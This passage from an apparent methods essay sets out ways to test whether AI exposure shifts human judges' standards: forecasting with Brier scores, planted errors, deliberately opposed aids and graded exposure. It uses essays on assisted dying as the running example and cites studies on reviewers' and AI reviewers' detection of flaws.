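The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. In the first round, many assumed that a method would work, because they had no results. In the second round they could see, for example, that an AI-generated idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than prompting a model to be empathetic. Reviewers still gave the second set of scores and could have absorbed an AI's standards, but it is harder to overrate a method when the results show that it does worse than a simple alternative.

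Nobody can carry out a moral position in this way, but many of the volunteers' essays will recommend a measure such as a waiting period or a second doctor's opinion. The researchers could give each pair of clinicians the recommendations from one essay and ask the two clinicians to apply them separately to 30 past cases. If the pairs agree on 27 cases using the aided essays and 21 using the unaided ones, the aided volunteers wrote clearer rules, though those rules could still be unjust.

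### Forecasts

Essays on assisted dying also make claims about the world, some of which will eventually prove right or wrong. Oregon, where assisted dying has been legal since 1997, publishes yearly figures on the patients who use the law, including the share who worried about being a burden. Each volunteer could state, without the AI's help, the probability that this share will rise next year.

The Brier score, a common way to mark a forecast, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

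Forecasts can therefore test the habit that the judges disagree about. On events that happen 80% of the time, a person who always says 80% will average 0.16, while one who hedges by always saying 50% will average a worse 0.25. Too much confidence also worsens the score. On events that happen 55% of the time, always saying 90% gives an average of 0.37. Users' scores should improve if the aid taught them to hedge only when the evidence is weak, but get worse if it taught them to hedge about everything, however much reviewers have come to like hedges.

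Forecasting tests need many questions to detect a small difference in accuracy. Suppose aided volunteers say 70% and unaided volunteers say 60% about events that happen 70% of the time. The aided group's scores will be better by only 0.01 on average, and researchers would need about 660 unrelated questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting more volunteers would not help, because the noise comes from how the events turn out. If the groups instead said 80% and 50% about events that happen 80% of the time, about 56 questions would be enough.

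It is less clear what a good forecasting record shows about questions with no answer key. Two volunteers could agree on every forecast about Oregon and still disagree about whether assisted dying should be legal. But some habits help with both kinds of question, such as looking for evidence against one's own view or noticing that two claims conflict. If three months with the aid made people worse at forecasting, that would be a reason to doubt it had improved those habits. Better forecasts would be weaker evidence in its favour, since the aid might have taught people facts about Oregon but not how to weigh relief from suffering against the protection of life.

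The researchers can also use the forecasts to check the ethicists' standards. If the ethicists give hedged essays an extra point, but the people who wrote them forecast no better than the others, the hedges probably don't reflect careful judgement about evidence.

### Planted errors

Researchers can plant one error in a sound essay, so that they know of a flaw judges should notice. They might invent a court case or make two paragraphs contradict each other. Some judges score the altered essay and others score the original. Both versions have the same style, so subtracting one average score from the other cancels out any taste for that style and shows how many points judges took off for the flaw. If lightly exposed judges take off 1.5 points and heavily exposed judges take off 0.4, exposure may have made the second group less alert to the flaw.

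However, reviewers may miss nearly every error. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. They cite a survey of peer review by their co-author Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University. Shah's slides, in NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), describe the design. Shah's team wrote a paper and three variants of it, and each variant had one major error in a claimed key contribution. The errors were in the main text, so reviewers could not have missed them just by skipping an appendix. The reviews came from the conference's real review process, at some point between 2022 and 2024.

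Accounts of the other reviews don't quite match. Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, reports from a talk that 54 reviewers made no comment on the faulty part, 19 thought it was sound and one found it fishy. Makkuni applies these figures, which total 74, to the paper with the most blatant error, but the slides give 79 reviews for the whole experiment. OpenAI's GPT-4 consistently found one of the three errors, found another only sometimes, after some steering, and never found the third. The slides list generalisability as an important limitation, and all the variants came from a single paper.

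A detection rate of one in 79 is too low to be much use for comparing judges. If the aided and unaided volunteers had 400 chances per group to find a flaw, each group would find about five. With flaws that about half the judges find, 400 chances per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points.

Low rates also depend as much on how carefully people read as on their standards, and they are not new. The economist Chris Blattman quotes a trial in which 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* each received three papers with nine major errors apiece. They found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training them made little difference. But such counts can understate how many errors reviewers are able to find. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from another of the journal's experiments recalled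 listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted them.

The researchers should therefore ask judges to list every error they find. They should also count false alarms, because a judge who objects to every sentence will catch every flaw. And they need to make sure nobody uses AI for this, because it can find many more flaws than people do. *PRISM* (2026) pooled the flaws that different reviewers had found in papers. One AI reviewer caught 64% of the critical flaws, while human reviews caught 31%.

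The results also depend on which flaws researchers plant. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had AI systems insert errors into published machine-learning papers. Each error had to undermine one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers filtered out trivial edits. The best model they tested, GPT-5, located 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 of them, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had created the seven missed errors by deleting information from the papers.

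This suggests a more specific test of exposure. Judges who learned from AI what to look for may overlook the same things that AI does. The researchers could plant some false statements and also remove some information, such as the sentence saying that a survey about fear of being a burden questioned only healthy people. Careless judges should miss many errors of both kinds. If heavily exposed judges catch as many false statements as the others but fewer omissions, they may have learned to overlook what the AI overlooks.

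To save reading time, the researchers could put several errors in one essay. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found no clear sign that a blatant error draws AI reviewers' attention away from a subtle one. The reviewers detected an error 47% of the time when the worst of the other errors in the paper was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. Human judges may behave differently, since they may stop reading once they find a fatal flaw.

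Researchers may also plant their own preferences, for example by replacing a firm conclusion with a hedge and calling that an error. *Tampered ML* (2026) helps guard against this by having people compare the original with the altered version, choose the sounder one, and then learn what the flaw was and say whether it was fair. If unexposed judges call the added hedge a flaw and exposed judges call it an improvement, planted errors can't settle the original disagreement. They work for mistakes that everyone would recognise once someone pointed them out.

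### Opposed aids

To test whether we can learn anything from people's approval, researchers can give them aids that lean opposite ways. Suppose they recruit 200 people, half for legalising assisted dying and half against. They randomly assign 50 from each side to an aid that argues for legalisation and the rest to one that argues against it. They slant the aids on purpose, as in the autocomplete experiments.

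In each group, 12 of the 100 people move to their aid's side, and 10 of those 12 later say they were right to move. So ten people approve of having moved to "yes" and ten approve of having moved to "no". If one answer is right, half of the approved moves went to the wrong one. People approved at the same rate whether they moved to the right answer or the wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 1), so their approval is no evidence of which answer is right. The researchers can conclude this without knowing the right answer.

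Unequal approval would be harder to interpret. If 10 of the 12 who moved to "yes" approved, but only 4 of the 12 who moved to "no" did, the arguments for "yes" might stand up better to reflection. But "yes" might also be the more popular view among the volunteers' friends, or one aid might argue better than the other.

The researchers also need a third group with no aid, because some people change their minds anyway. If 3 in 100 unaided people move each way, the aids account for only about 9 of each 12 moves. Twelve people are also too few to compare approval rates precisely. Even if the observed rates were equal, the true rates could differ by about 30 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 900 people per group.

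The same test works on reviewers. One panel of ethicists spends three months with an aid that praises balanced, hedged essays, while another panel uses an aid that praises essays for committing to a view. Both panels then score the same aided and unaided essays from the main trial. If the two leanings are equally strong, the panels see:

gain seen = true gain + shared leaning ± opposed leaning

Suppose the true gain is 0.2 points, and the two panels lean 0.6 points in opposite directions but share no leaning. One panel sees a gain of 0.8 and the other a loss of 0.4. The gap of 1.2 points shows how much a panel's verdict can depend on which aid it used, and the average of the two verdicts is the true gain.

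Now suppose that using either aid also led the ethicists to reward smooth, orderly prose, which adds 0.5 to the gain that each panel sees. The panels then see gains of 1.3 and 0.1. The gap is still 1.2, but the average is 0.7, and the scores don't show that 0.5 of it came from the aids. Using opposed aids can't reveal a leaning that both aids share, or one that all the ethicists picked up before the experiment.

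Researchers should also think about what happens to participants afterwards. In the autocomplete experiments, telling people about the slant did not undo its effect. That is a good reason to be cautious about deliberately changing people's views on assisted dying, and perhaps to test opposed aids on a less serious question first.

### Graded exposure

Even if every judge has used AI, some will have used it more than others. The researchers can plot the gain each judge sees in the aided essays against her hours of AI use. They can fit a straight line and extend it back to zero hours to estimate what an unexposed judge would have seen.

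In the table, the true gain is always 0.2, and the middle columns show the gain seen by judges with different amounts of exposure.

| What is happening | 500 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,500 hours | Estimate at zero hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour has the same effect | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| The early hours have the most effect | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| The lightest users also dislike AI | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |

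The method gives the right answer in the first row. In the second, judges adopt most of the AI's standards in their first few hundred hours, and the line doesn't show this because it has no points in that range. In the third, the lightest users' dislike of AI pushes the estimate below zero.

The kind of selection in the third row is common. In Kim and colleagues' survey, reviewers who had not used AI mostly said they had little need for it or objected to it on principle.

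Judges will also misremember how much they have used AI, which makes the line too flat. If errors in their reports halved the slope in the first row, the estimate at zero hours of use would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Judges who have never used AI may also still have been exposed to it.

Extending the line also becomes less precise as light users disappear. If m is the judges' average exposure and d is its standard deviation, then:

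standard error at zero = standard error of the average gain × √(1 + (m/d)²)

If m and d are both 1,000 hours, the estimate at zero is about 1.4 times as uncertain as the average gain. If everyone has used AI for about 1,000 hours and d is only 250, the ratio rises to 4.1. In the second case, a panel of 100 judges whose individual gains typically vary by 1.5 points would give a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, which is too wide to detect a gain of 0.2 points.

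Light users are already a minority in some fields. Before the ICML experiment, only 16.2% of reviewers said they preferred the rule against AI, and nearly everyone with permission to use it reported doing so. The researchers could avoid selection bias by assigning extra hours of AI use at random, but they would learn little about the effect of the first fifty hours by giving fifty more to someone who has already had 1,000. The anchor works could provide a data point at zero hours, since judges scored them before chatbots were common, but only for old essays.

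### Which test suits which question

An essay on assisted dying may have to deal with a factual question (does a legal option make patients feel like a burden?), a practical one (which safeguards work?) and a purely moral one (is it ever right to help someone die?).

| Test | Factual questions | Practical questions | Purely moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later results | Good, once the evidence arrives | Best, if someone can try the proposal | No result to wait for |
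| Forecasts | Best, with enough questions | Good for predicting what a proposal will do | Indirect, through shared habits of reasoning |
| Planted errors | Good | Good | Only for mistakes of fact or logic in the argument |
| Opposed aids | Useful while the answer is unknown | Useful until results arrive | Best, because no answer key is needed |
| Graded exposure | Supporting evidence only | Supporting evidence only | Supporting evidence only |
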